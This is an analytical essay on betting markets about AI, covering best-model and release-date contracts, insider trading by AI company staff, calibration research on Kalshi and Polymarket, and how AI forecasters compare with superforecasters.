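Much of the money bet on AI goes to questions that expert panels rarely forecast, such as which company will have the best model at the end of the month and when a company will release its next one. These contracts open and settle all year, so in principle they offer plenty of evidence about how well bettors follow the industry. But an AI company's own staff may know the answers in advance.

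### From votes to a payout

Polymarket's monthly market is a set of yes-or-no claims, one for each company. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* reproduces the rules for August 2025. The company whose model had the highest score on the Arena's text leaderboard at noon New York time on 31 August would win. A tie would go to the company whose name came first alphabetically, so Anthropic would have won a tie with Google, OpenAI or xAI.

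The Arena's scores come from visitors' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. On its scale, a model with score a beats a model with score b with probability

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((b − a)/400)).

A model that leads by 10 points wins about 51.4% of its contests with the runner-up. If those two models met only each other, it would take roughly 4,600 votes to distinguish 51.4% from 50% with 95% confidence. The Arena also uses their results against other models, which helps separate them. The contract pays the leader's backers in full however small the lead is, so in a close race traders are partly betting on who happens to vote that month.

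The August rules also specified the ranking with "style control" off. Style control is a statistical adjustment for features such as length and formatting, which can win votes for an answer that is no more useful. The adjusted and unadjusted rankings can have different leaders.

After the deadline, Polymarket's oracle settles the market in the usual way, and only the claim on the winning company pays out.

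### GPT-5 and the August 2025 market

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, while this market was open. On 31 August, the contract on Google paid out and the one on OpenAI expired worthless.

OpenAI's price had swung widely before then. Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* lists the prices some of the leading traders paid, but not the dates. One bought No at 26.8 cents, so Yes must have cost around 73 cents at some point. Another bought No at 97.8 cents, when Yes was worth about 2 cents. Others paid between 16 and 52 cents for Yes. At 73 cents, the market's forecast gets a Brier score of about 0.53 (lower is better), which is worse than a coin toss.

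Traders most likely bid up OpenAI's price as the launch of GPT-5 approached and sold once they had seen the model, but the prices are undated, so we can't confirm this. GPT-5 disappointed many people. Evans (2025), in *17 August 2025*, called it another incremental improvement and described a backlash against the way Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had talked it up. Traders who took that talk seriously would have expected a bigger lead than GPT-5 could deliver.

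Some traders may also have misread the rules. A trader who correctly expected GPT-5 to lead the table with style control on could still have lost, because that table didn't count. It is hard to say how much of the swing came from this mistake and how much from overestimating the model.

Traders exchanged more money on whether xAI would finish first ($1.7 million) than on whether Google, the eventual winner, would ($1.3 million).

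### What a correct call says about capability

Traders who bet on Google in August 2025 correctly predicted a ranking, which is much narrower than predicting progress in AI. Visitors to the Arena vote on answers to requests they choose themselves, and many can't check whether a long technical answer is correct, which is one reason to share the Asterisk essay's doubts about ranking AI by popular vote. The contract's payout also depends only on which company is on top, so a trader who picked that company collects the same dollar whether every model has improved enormously since the previous month or none has.

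A contract on the score itself avoids part of this problem. Struct lists a 2026 Polymarket contract on whether Google's next model will enter the Arena ranking with at least 1520 points. In one trade, No sold at 95.4 cents, which implies about a 5% chance that the model will reach that score. The market settles on the score at noon the day after the model appears, when the model may still have relatively few votes. Arena scores also measure models against each other, so this contract is still about relative strength.

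Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* describes an alternative from MNX, a cryptocurrency exchange that Manifold's Stephen Grugett is building with Ian Philips. One of its products is a bet on the highest score any AI will reach by the end of 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The price of that bet would be some evidence of how fast AI is improving, whichever company is ahead.

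### When will the next model come out?

Contracts on release dates need a definition of "released". Polymarket's GPT-5 contracts required OpenAI to announce the model and open it to the general public. An open beta or a waiting list that anyone could join counted, but a closed test did not. The name also mattered, so a product called ChatGPT-5o would have counted but GPT-4.5 would not. The single-day contract, Struct's *Will GPT-5 be released on August 7?*, drew 1,305 traders and about $2 million.

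Traders predicted the release of GPT-5 fairly well. A few days before the launch, according to Digital Money Box's *Betting Markets Suggest Open AI Will Release GPT-5 This Week*, they put the chance of a release by 10 August at 75%, which gives a Brier score of 0.06. They had plenty of public clues, including Altman's remarks on a podcast and on X and several leaks to the press. But some people speculated that new accounts making large purchases belonged to insiders, and the price alone can't show whether traders were relying on public clues or inside information.

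Leaks can change these prices quickly. Miller (2026), in *Market Odds Surge for GPT-5.5 Release Amid Speculation and Leaks*, reported on 23 April 2026 that Polymarket traders gave GPT-5.5 a 93% chance of release by the end of that day, up from 64% a week before. The price for a release by 30 April had risen from 89% to 98.9%. Subtracting the first price from the second gives the chance of a release from 24 to 30 April, which fell from 25% to about 6%. Traders were already fairly sure that the model would come out in April, so the leak, from OpenAI's coding tool Codex, mostly changed their estimate of which week. The 93% forecast also had only hours left to run, so it deserves much less credit than the 64% one.

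### How often does the favourite win?

Nobody seems to have published how often the favourite a week or a month before the end won in markets on model releases and leaderboards. Asterisk scored thousands of Polymarket and Kalshi markets at fixed intervals before they ended, but it did not score this group separately.

Isolated prices can't show how accurate these markets are. For example, an undated listing on Struct gives Anthropic a 91% chance of having the best model at the end of June 2026 and Google 7%. That would be a bold forecast if it was made in January, but trivial by 29 June, particularly if Anthropic was already ahead.

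A useful tally would also need to compare the markets with the simplest rule, that whichever company leads now will still lead at the end of the month. Traders add something only if they beat that rule, which means predicting changes of leader. Twelve monthly markets a year are too few to learn much from quickly. If every favourite truly had an 80% chance, eight or fewer of the twelve would still win in about one year in five, so a critic could easily mistake an unlucky year for bad forecasting.

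Researchers seldom put such questions to expert panels, so there are few expert forecasts to compare with the traders'. The Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey was open for three weeks, and most of a monthly contract would have run by the time it closed. Researchers studying how AI will affect science or the economy also have little reason to ask experts which company will be a few points ahead on the Arena. A release date depends on decisions inside one company, so the people making those decisions are best placed to forecast it, and expertise in machine learning is of limited use.

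### The market on the extinction statement

A Manifold market from May 2023 is the best-documented example of insiders affecting a price. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, was preparing a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed it. On 20 May, ten days before publication, someone who knew about the statement opened markets on whether another well-recognised statement on AI risk would appear by the end of May, June or July.

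The May market opened at 50%, and traders with no inside knowledge soon pushed it down to 10%. One user kept buying Yes in bets of around 300 mana (about $3), and others kept selling the price back down. On 23 May a person who had seen the statement, the signatories and the release date told two others, and all three bet heavily on Yes.

The Center for AI Safety feared a leak before its press campaign was ready and asked the market's creator to delete the market. He sold his Yes shares and asked Manifold to remove it, but Manifold had no policy of deleting markets to protect secrets. His attempts to make the market less visible drew more attention to it. Insiders then posted many jokes in the comments, and some traders concluded that the price was high only because of the jokes.

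Several insiders also agreed not to buy above 55%, so that they could keep getting cheap shares without revealing themselves. They knew each share would pay a dollar, so buying at 55 cents would return 82% within days. One of Manifold's best forecasters was 95% sure that somebody had inside information, but he was unsure of the timing. On 29 May he put the chance of a statement by the end of the month at 55%. He bet No on May and Yes on June and July, and lost a lot of mana overall.

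Katja Grace, who led the 2016 survey of AI researchers, had signed the statement and had heard when it would come out. She stayed up refreshing the page and bought Yes only once the statement was public, raising the price from 59% to 92%. The centre announced the statement on Twitter 24 minutes later.

The early price of 10% has a Brier score of 0.81, and the price of 59% just before publication has a score of 0.17. Nearly all of that improvement seems to have come from insiders who knew about the statement or traders who guessed what the insiders were doing. One of the insiders later warned that insiders traded heavily on many of Manifold's AI markets.

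### Staff at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on Polymarket and other prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff about the firing in an internal message. The company did not name the employee or describe the trades, so it isn't known whether they concerned a model release.

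Other traders may have done the same. Gizmodo reported that Unusual Whales, a financial data company, flagged 77 positions in 60 Polymarket wallets as possible insider bets on OpenAI, including bets on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator Sora. In the most striking cluster, 13 new wallets staked $309,486, almost $24,000 each on average, before OpenAI launched its ChatGPT browser, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Use of Confidential Data on Prediction Markets*. These are only suspicions, because a search for new accounts that made large, correct bets will also find some lucky people, and anyone who had seen a leak could have made the same trades.

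The evidence from Google is more detailed but has less to do with AI. In May 2026, US prosecutors charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google software engineer based in Switzerland, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering. In *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that he used an internal data tool to bet about $2.75 million on Polymarket between October and December 2025, under the name AlphaRaccoon, and made about $1.2 million. The bets were on Google's annual list of the most-searched people. Fortune (2026) reported that he allegedly backed the rapper Kendrick Lamar at first, then placed new bets when internal data showed the singer D4vd leading.

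The same account, AlphaRaccoon, may also have previously made $150,000 by correctly predicting the release of Google's Gemini 3.0, according to a claim by an X user repeated in the newsletter The Prediction Report. The evidence is thin, but there was money to be made on the release. A contract on a Gemini 3.0 release on 17 November 2025 alone drew 448 traders and $497,000, according to Struct.

Spagnuolo is on leave from Google and has asked the court to dismiss the charges. His lawyers argue that the bets were ordinary gambling not covered by US commodities law, that he is a foreigner who traded on a foreign platform, and that the information had no commercial value to Google, according to Slashdot's *Google Engineer Accused of Polymarket Insider Trading Says He Was Just Gambling* (2026).

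### What the law and the platforms forbid

In the stock market, company insiders owe a duty to the shareholders they trade with. An event contract has no shareholders, so the CFTC relies on a narrower idea called misappropriation, which bars a trader from using confidential information in breach of a duty to its source, such as an employer. National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* reviews the CFTC's four cases so far, none of which involves a bet on AI. One was against the former congressman George Santos over bets on his own attendance at a speech. The information was his, so instead of insider trading, the CFTC charged him with manipulating the market through misleading statements.

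This apparently means that an AI company's staff would not be misappropriating information if the company allowed them to bet on its release dates, though misleading the public about the dates could still be manipulation. Companies have good reasons to forbid such bets. OpenAI says its policies already do, and National Law Review's *New Bets, New Risks* lists product-release dates among the confidential information that employers should cover in their trading rules.

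The law also applies only if the contract is a "swap", which generally requires an event with some economic consequence. It isn't obvious that who was most searched on Google has one. The release of a major AI model should qualify more easily, since it can affect the revenue of several large companies. In October 2026 a federal judge in New York declined to dismiss a similar case against a soldier accused of betting on a secret military operation. Legal 500's *Court Allows First Prediction Market Insider Trading Prosecution To Proceed* (2026) explains that the judge left the swap question for trial but accepted that the law covers misappropriation. Spagnuolo is charged in the same court, but his argument about trading from abroad raises a separate issue.

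Some platforms' rules may be stricter than the law, according to Legal 500's *Prediction Markets And Market Misconduct* (2026). Kalshi and Polymarket announced bans on insider trading on 23 March 2026, although their terms already prohibited it, as the gambling-law writer I. Nelson Rose points out. Kalshi's penalties can be large compared with the bets. Fortune (2026) reported that it suspended a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast for two years and fined him $20,000 after he traded about $4,000 on markets about MrBeast's videos.

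Kalshi's chief executive, Tarek Mansour, argues that insiders are easy to catch because everyone can see the trades. In The Block's *'You're committing crime in broad daylight'* (2026), he says that about 100 people complained within minutes of Santos's bets. Public scrutiny works well when the suspect is a famous man betting on himself, but an unknown engineer who buys a few hundred dollars of Yes two days before a model launch looks like any other trader. On Polymarket's international site, the public sees only a wallet address or a nickname.

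### Do insiders improve the forecast?

Insider trading helps people who read a market's price without betting. If OpenAI's staff know that a model will come out on Thursday and buy Yes until the price reaches 95%, everyone else can learn the date from the price. If insiders are banned from trading, people who know less set the price.

The other traders pay for that information. Suppose a claim has a 50% chance of paying a dollar, one trader in ten knows the outcome, and the rest buy or sell at random. If the claim is going to pay, 55% of orders will be to buy, and if it isn't, only 45% will. To break even, a dealer who trades with everyone must charge 55 cents when selling and can pay only 45 cents when buying. Each outsider loses 5 cents a claim on average. If half the traders know the outcome, the prices become 75 and 25 cents, and outsiders lose 25 cents. At some point outsiders stop trading,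 and then insiders have nobody to profit from and little reason to reveal anything.

Informed traders can make money only if someone else loses it. In a post that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, lists three groups who might: people with bad opinions, sponsors who subsidise a market to learn something, and people who use it as insurance. Heavy insider trading would drive away the people with bad opinions fastest once they noticed it, and Buterin thinks today's markets depend on them. A sponsor might accept the losses as the cost of the information, which could justify letting insiders trade in a subsidised market, but not in one where the public pays without realising it.

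Trading on leaked information can also harm people outside the market. David Miller, the CFTC's head of enforcement, says the victims are the people whose information is stolen. The Center for AI Safety had a similar complaint in 2023. Manifold readers learned a few days early about a statement that was coming anyway, but the centre risked having the news break before it was ready.

Insiders also don't always make the price accurate. In the 2023 market, they knew the statement was coming but held the price at 55% so they could keep buying cheaply. An insider wants the price to stay wrong until she has finished buying. An insider with little money or a strong fear of being caught may never move the price very far.

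### Whose forecast is it?

A good record on release dates is therefore weak evidence that a crowd of amateurs can forecast AI. When a price jumps two days before a launch, outsiders may have pieced together public clues, or a few employees may have placed bets. The extinction market looked accurate by the end, but traders without inside knowledge had first pushed it the wrong way. Some of them worked out from other people's bets that something was coming, which takes skill at reading traders rather than at forecasting AI.

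How much inside information matters depends on the question. Nobody in 2022 could have known that an AI would win olympiad gold by 2025, so Manifold's early prices on that market can't have come from leaks. But by 18 July 2025, people at OpenAI had seen their model's answers. Traders recalled a Manifold price of about 40% or less just before the company's announcement, so if insiders were betting on that market, they weren't betting enough to show in the price.

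Expert panels can also include people with inside information. Company staff on the Forecasting Research Institute's current panel may know about unreleased models, and at least one participant in its 2022 tournament had learned GPT-4's result early. But a panel's organisers know who answered and count each person once. On Polymarket, a single employee with $100,000 can outweigh hundreds of people betting $50 each, and nobody could tell from the price.

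## How far can a market price on AI be read as a probability?

There are too few AI markets to test their calibration properly, but Kalshi and Polymarket have settled hundreds of thousands of markets on other subjects, and researchers have compared those prices with the outcomes. The prices are informative but have systematic errors, which should matter most for contracts that are years from settlement or attract little trading. Many of the most interesting AI questions are both years from settlement and little traded.

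### Prices against outcomes

In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) studied 46,282 Kalshi contracts from 2021 to April 2025, leaving out any with less than $1,000 of trading. For each, they took the last price before closing and, where possible, a price from each of the ten days before that. Higher-priced contracts won more often, and the average error shrank as closing approached, falling steeply on the last day.

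Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, looked further ahead, using 353 million trades on both platforms up to the end of 2025. He fitted the equation

logit(q) = a + b × logit(p),

where p is the price, q is how often claims at that price paid out, and logit(x) is the logarithm of the odds, ln(x/(1 − x)). When a is near zero, a slope b of 1 means that prices match outcomes, and a slope above 1 means that prices sit too close to 50%. On Kalshi the average slope was 0.99 in the last hour before closing and 1.32 more than a month out. At 1.32, claims priced at 80 cents pay out about 86% of the time and claims priced at 20 cents about 14%. Someone reading a long-dated price should therefore move it a few points away from 50%.

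Neither study has a technology category. The closest is the "Tech" group in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026), which analysed 588 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to March 2026. The group has 3,656 settled markets, only some of them about AI. In the table, the Kalshi figures are from Le and the Polymarket figures are from Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, with every market counted equally. Calibration error is the average gap between price and outcome across ten price bands.

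| Subject | Kalshi Brier score (lower is better) | Kalshi calibration error | Polymarket return, claims under 10 cents | Polymarket return, claims at 90 cents or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 0.119 | 11.7 points | −16% | +1.0% |
| Sport | 0.185 | 0.8 points | +2% | −0.2% |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.174 | 0.7 points | −15% | +0.6% |
| Finance | 0.156 | 1.6 points | −3% | +0.1% |
| Weather | 0.172 | 1.6 points | −25% | +0.5% |
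| Entertainment and culture | 0.160 | 2.2 points | −26% | +0.7% |
| Technology | no figure | no figure | −21% | +0.8% |

Politics has the best Brier score and the worst calibration. This is possible because a Brier score is a penalty for poor calibration, minus a credit for separating events that happen from events that don't, plus the uncertainty of the questions themselves. The sum is 0.024 − 0.147 + 0.242 for politics and 0.000 − 0.063 + 0.248 for sport. Political traders were much better than sports traders at telling likely events from unlikely ones, but their prices were too close to 50 cents. Going by the slope alone, a political claim priced at 70 cents a week before closing had about an 83% chance.

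Unlike Le, Bürgi and colleagues found a weaker bias in Kalshi's political markets than in its markets on most other subjects. They counted each contract's daily price equally, whereas Le gave more weight to heavily traded contracts, so a few huge election markets could account for much of the difference in their results.

For technology, the evidence supports only a rough answer. When every market is weighted equally, buyers of cheap technology claims did clearly worse than buyers of cheap sports claims. The comparison with politics depends on the method. Technology looks slightly worse in the table, but when Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe pooled all the money, buyers lost 19% on cheap technology claims and 46% on cheap politics claims. There is no good reason to think that technology prices are unusually accurate or inaccurate.

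### Why cheap claims tend to cost too much

Gamblers have long overpaid for outsiders at the racetrack, a pattern economists call favourite-longshot bias. If a claim costs 5 cents and wins 3% of the time, its buyers lose 40% of their money on average. If a claim costs 95 cents and wins 98% of the time, its buyers gain about 3%. The price is off by only two or three points in both cases, but an error of two points is large relative to a price of 5 cents. On Kalshi, buyers of claims priced under 10 cents lost more than 60% of what they spent, after fees.

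The bias measured on Polymarket depends on how the researchers averaged returns. Cheap claims lost 6.3% when every market counted equally and 19.3% when every dollar counted equally, though the second figure is too uncertain to rule out no loss. When the researchers grouped related markets into events, such as all the candidates in one election, and counted each event equally, cheap claims gained 4.1%. Events with many claims tended to have worse returns. A monthly market on the best AI model resembles those events because it has a claim for every company.

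The Kalshi pattern has several possible explanations. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced it with a model in which traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities. Inexperience doesn't seem to be the main cause, because Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that traders lost money on cheap claims at every level of experience. Traders may also prefer to bet that something will happen. In *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, Bartlett (2026) analyzed 41.6 million Kalshi trades and found that people bet too much on Yes in markets that mostly settle No. Questions about whether an AI will do something remarkable by a deadline seem likely to attract this kind of betting.

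The bias is usually harmless for someone who only reads the price, since it makes little difference whether an obscure company has a 3% or a 2% chance of topping a leaderboard. It matters more for rare and serious events, where a price of 3 cents on something with a 1% chance would triple the apparent risk.

### Money locked up until settlement

A trader who buys a claim can't use the money elsewhere until she sells the claim or the market settles. Suppose a claim pays $1 in 18 months if the answer is Yes, she is 95% sure of Yes, and she could earn 5% a year in a savings account. The claim is worth 0.95/1.05^1.5 to her, or about 88 cents, so she won't pay 90 cents for it even though she thinks Yes has a 95% chance.

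The price doesn't have to fall to 88 cents, because someone would have to bet against Yes to push it there. A trader with the same beliefs values a No claim at 0.05/1.05^1.5, or 4.6 cents, so she would bet against Yes only if Yes cost more than 95.4 cents. Between 88.3 and 95.4 cents, she would expect neither bet to earn more than the savings account, so traders who share her estimate have no reason to correct the price.

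In general, if p is the probability and d is today's value of a dollar paid at settlement, the price can sit anywhere from p × d to 1 − (1 − p) × d. This band is always 1 − d wide, which is 7 cents here. For an event with a 3% chance, it runs from about 3 to 10 cents, so nearly all the room for error is above the true figure, while for likely events nearly all of it is below. Long-dated prices should therefore be biased towards 50%, which fits what Le measured. Bürgi and colleagues cite an earlier study by Page and Clemen, who found the same bias on the old exchange InTrade, but only in contracts far from closing, and explained it this way.

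Interest can't be the whole explanation, because Kalshi's cheap contracts were overpriced even in their last ten days, when the forgone interest on a dollar is only about a tenth of a cent. A platform can shrink the band by paying interest on open positions. If it paid 4% while savings accounts paid 5%, the 7 cents in this example would fall to about 1.4 cents.

### Thin markets and inflated volume

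To push a price up ten points on an exchange, a trader has to buy every standing offer in between. Bürgi and colleagues show the offers in a Kalshi market on US inflation in May 2025. The cheapest Yes claims cost 32 cents, but only $33.60 worth were available. Another $3,336 worth were available at 33 cents. So about $34 was enough to raise the lowest offer by one cent, and the next cent would have cost about a hundred times as much.

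Even less money can move the percentage on Kalshi's website, because it shows the price of the last trade. The last trade in the inflation market was at 28 cents, so one person buying a single claim for 32 cents would have raised the displayed chance by four points. The median contract in their data attracted $8,982 in total, and many AI contracts are probably no bigger.

Manifold's automated market maker makes it easy to calculate the cost of moving a price. In its simplest version, moving a market from 50% to 60% costs about 22 mana for every 100 mana in the pool.

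Heavier trading doesn't reliably correct mispricing. Bürgi and colleagues sorted Kalshi contracts into five groups by volume and found the bias in all of them. It was strongest in the least traded group, with no clear trend among the rest. Higher volume may help most on longer-running questions, where Asterisk found a link between volume and accuracy.

Reported volume can also exaggerate how much people have staked. *Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?*, by Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, reports $67 billion of volume across 588 million Polymarket trades. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, using the same group's data, find that the buyers paid $24.6 billion, probably because volume counts each claim at its one-dollar payout. If so, a million claims bought at 1 cent each appear as $1 million of volume, though the buyers spent $10,000. This may explain why Meituan, which never had a serious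 chance, accounted for a quarter of the volume in the January 2026 market on the best AI model.

Some trades may be wash trades, which people make with themselves or with partners to make a market look busy. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe screened for these by measuring how concentrated each account's trading was among its partners. They excluded purchases by the most concentrated 17.7% of accounts, which had spent 3.9% of the money. Most of those accounts could be innocent, because anyone who has traded with only one or two others automatically fails the screen. A ring of many accounts trading in rotation would pass it. The screen is a precaution and doesn't measure how common wash trading is on Polymarket or in AI markets.

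### Play money against cash

There is little good evidence on whether betting real money makes forecasts more accurate. Real-money markets did better in Brier.fyi's comparison, but few questions are the same across platforms, as the olympiad contracts showed.

Locked-up money may distort play-money prices more than cash prices. Mana, Manifold's play money, earns no bank interest, but a skilled user can put it into other bets. Suppose he can earn 30% a year that way. In February 2022, when the olympiad market stood at 40%, a No share cost 60 mana and would pay 100 in about three and a half years. Even if he had been certain that no AI would win gold, buying No would have returned only 16% a year, less than his other bets. That may be partly why the price stayed so high.

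This argument applies much less to markets that close soon. Over a month, the same trader gives up only about 2% by leaving his mana in one bet. Manifold's prices on next month's model release should therefore be easier to read as probabilities than its prices on the next decade.

### Contracts on general AI

Contracts on AGI combine these distortions. In January 2026, a contract on whether OpenAI would achieve AGI before 2030 was priced at 40%. At 5% interest, a dollar paid four years later is worth about 82 cents. If the platform paid no interest, a price of 40 cents would be consistent with traders agreeing on any probability between 27% and 49%. That range doesn't account for people who enjoy betting on Yes or for the cost of moving the price.

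Calibration studies can't narrow the range much. Kalshi opened in 2021, so very few multi-year contracts can have settled, and the longest time category in Le's analysis is "more than a month". A correction that works for a three-month election market may not work for a four-year technology market.

The wording is a further problem because people disagree about what AGI means, and if the company's own announcement settles the question, traders are forecasting a corporate decision as well as a technical achievement. The olympiad markets could hardly settle Yes without a gold-level score, but a company can announce AGI when most experts think it hasn't built it. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a system that most experts would accept as AGI, and the company has an 80% chance of announcing AGI if that system exists and a 15% chance if it doesn't. The claim is then worth 28 cents before interest,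 and 12 of those cents come from the chance of an announcement that most experts would reject.

A price of 40% on AGI by 2030 shows that traders consider it neither absurd nor nearly certain, but the price isn't precise enough to show that the chance is 40% rather than 30%. If more than a handful of people were trading, a change in the price over a few weeks is probably more informative than its level, because the interest rate and the wording of the question stay the same.

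### Who sets the price now

Most people who bet on these platforms have little lasting influence on the price. Akey and colleagues found that 1% of Polymarket's profitable users took 76.5% of the profits. The winners mostly posted standing offers and waited, while the losers mostly accepted existing offers. Bürgi and colleagues found a similar split on Kalshi, where people who accepted offers lost 31% on the average contract and people who made them lost 10%. The people who post standing offers have most of the control over the price because their offers determine the prices at which everyone else can trade.

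FlowingData's *more people losing money in prediction markets* (2026) summarises a Washington Post analysis in which many of Polymarket's biggest winners appeared to be professionals placing thousands or millions of automated bets. Others probably had inside knowledge. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe describe work by Gómez-Cram and colleagues, who identified a small group of consistently skilled traders on Polymarket. Prices tended to be more accurate after this group had traded.

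AI questions may attract fewer professionals than elections or cryptocurrency because there is less to win. Technology accounts for 1.1% of the money spent on Polymarket, and the average purchase in that category is about $45, compared with $123 in politics. But software that can research a question for a few dollars can afford to trade in markets too small to justify a human expert's time.

### How good are the AI forecasters?

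The best public test is ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. Every two weeks it gives AI systems 500 yes-or-no questions. Software generates half of them from public data, for example on whether an inflation measure will rise. The other half come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. All the questions are about future events, so no system can have seen the answers in training. The scoring adjusts for question difficulty because different forecasters answer different questions.

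In October 2025, superforecasters were still more accurate than AI models. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gave them an adjusted Brier score of 0.081, against 0.101 for the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 (lower is better). Members of the public ranked 22nd, down from second a year earlier. Extending the trend, the researchers expected AI to match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028.

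AI systems seem to have matched superforecasters a little early. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one measured 41% of the time. For the other two companies, the figure is around 15%, so their systems could easily be somewhat worse than superforecasters. On the questions taken from forecasting platforms, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median.

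The superforecasters in this comparison last made predictions in 2024, so the Institute estimates how they would do on today's questions through a chain of AI models that answered overlapping sets of questions. It planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. AI systems on the main leaderboard also receive the current market price with each market question. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 mostly copied this price, with a correlation of 0.994 between its forecasts and the market's. A system that copies the price can score well while adding almost nothing to what traders already know.

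Results from Metaculus support a more cautious conclusion. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, ordinary AI models as of May 2026 were nearly as accurate as the site's combined crowd forecast but much less accurate than its professional forecasters. Specialised systems do better. One from a company called Preseen came third in the spring Metaculus Cup, behind two humans, but had dropped to around 40th by the middle of the summer contest. Two other AI systems that had done well in spring stayed in the top ten. The spring contest had only about fifty questions, so luck could have had a large effect on the rankings.

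The traders' own stories are more dramatic and much less reliable. Preseen's founder told Scott Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Another founder, from FutureSearch, claimed to have beaten the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them, but he reports no audited accounts, and founders whose bots lost money have less reason to tell him. Even if the Kalshi story is true, the AI need not have better judgement than a superforecaster, because a bot can check hundreds of markets a week and find small mistakes that no person has time to look for. Preseen's founder said he couldn't repeat the result, because his AI had already taken the easy money and similar bots were competing for the rest.

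These results suggest that a price on Polymarket or Kalshi reflects more than the opinion of ordinary people. Amateurs may place many of the bets, but professionals who trade with software have the most to gain from correcting the price. Agreement between platforms is also weaker evidence if bots read one platform's price and trade towards it on another. It is unclear how much this affects AI questions, because neither ForecastBench nor the Metaculus Cup scores them separately and there seems to be no public count of bots in these markets. In the markets with the least trading, the price may still be one enthusiast's guess.

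### Do these prices tell anyone anything useful?

The Asterisk essay argues that accuracy is the wrong concern because hardly anybody uses the forecasts. It sorts 6,797 potentially useful markets by the kind of benefit they might bring. The markets it rates highest track risks such as wars, where shippers, energy traders and journalists have a clear use for the odds. According to the essay, AI markets could one day provide new information, but it is unclear what someone choosing a model supplier or writing a regulation would learn from the current ones. The essay also reports that useful markets stopped becoming more accurate after early 2025, even though the platforms kept growing.

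He adds in a footnote that many market prices that seem to reveal something new only reflect what insiders already knew, and that he expects new information to come mainly from long-running questions. But interest distorts prices most on those questions, and calibration studies provide the least evidence about them. A contract on next week's top model avoids both problems but provides very little information.

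Daniel Reeves has raised a different doubt, citing a 2010 study he co-wrote in which markets on American football and film revenues beat simple statistical models by only 3 to 6%. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander replies that the percentages make the gain look smaller than it is. In football, the simplest model used only which team was at home, and a better one added each team's win-loss record. The market improved on the better model by half as much as that model had improved on the simplest one. Sports leagues also try hard to keep their games unpredictable. The football market's Brier score beat a constant guess of 50% by about 0.04, while the professionals on Metaculus, where many questions concern world politics, beat it by 0.13.

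AI progress probably lies between the two. It follows trends more closely than football does, which makes it easier to forecast but also gives simple models a better chance of matching the crowd. In the 2022 tournament, the forecasters' medians did not clearly beat a method that extended the current trend. A test of whether a market on AI benchmarks adds information should therefore compare its prices with that method, not with a coin flip.

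Alexander also estimates that if a market stands at 50% and the event is going to happen, the best possible AI forecaster would on average say between 54% and 62%. He would welcome even that improvement, because he usually knows roughly how likely something is and consults a market to learn whether it's more like 55% or 75%. It is reasonable to expect that precision from a contract that settles within weeks and has plenty of traders. On the four-year AGI contract, locked-up money alone could make the price imprecise by 18 points, which is more than the 4 to 12 points he hopes to gain.
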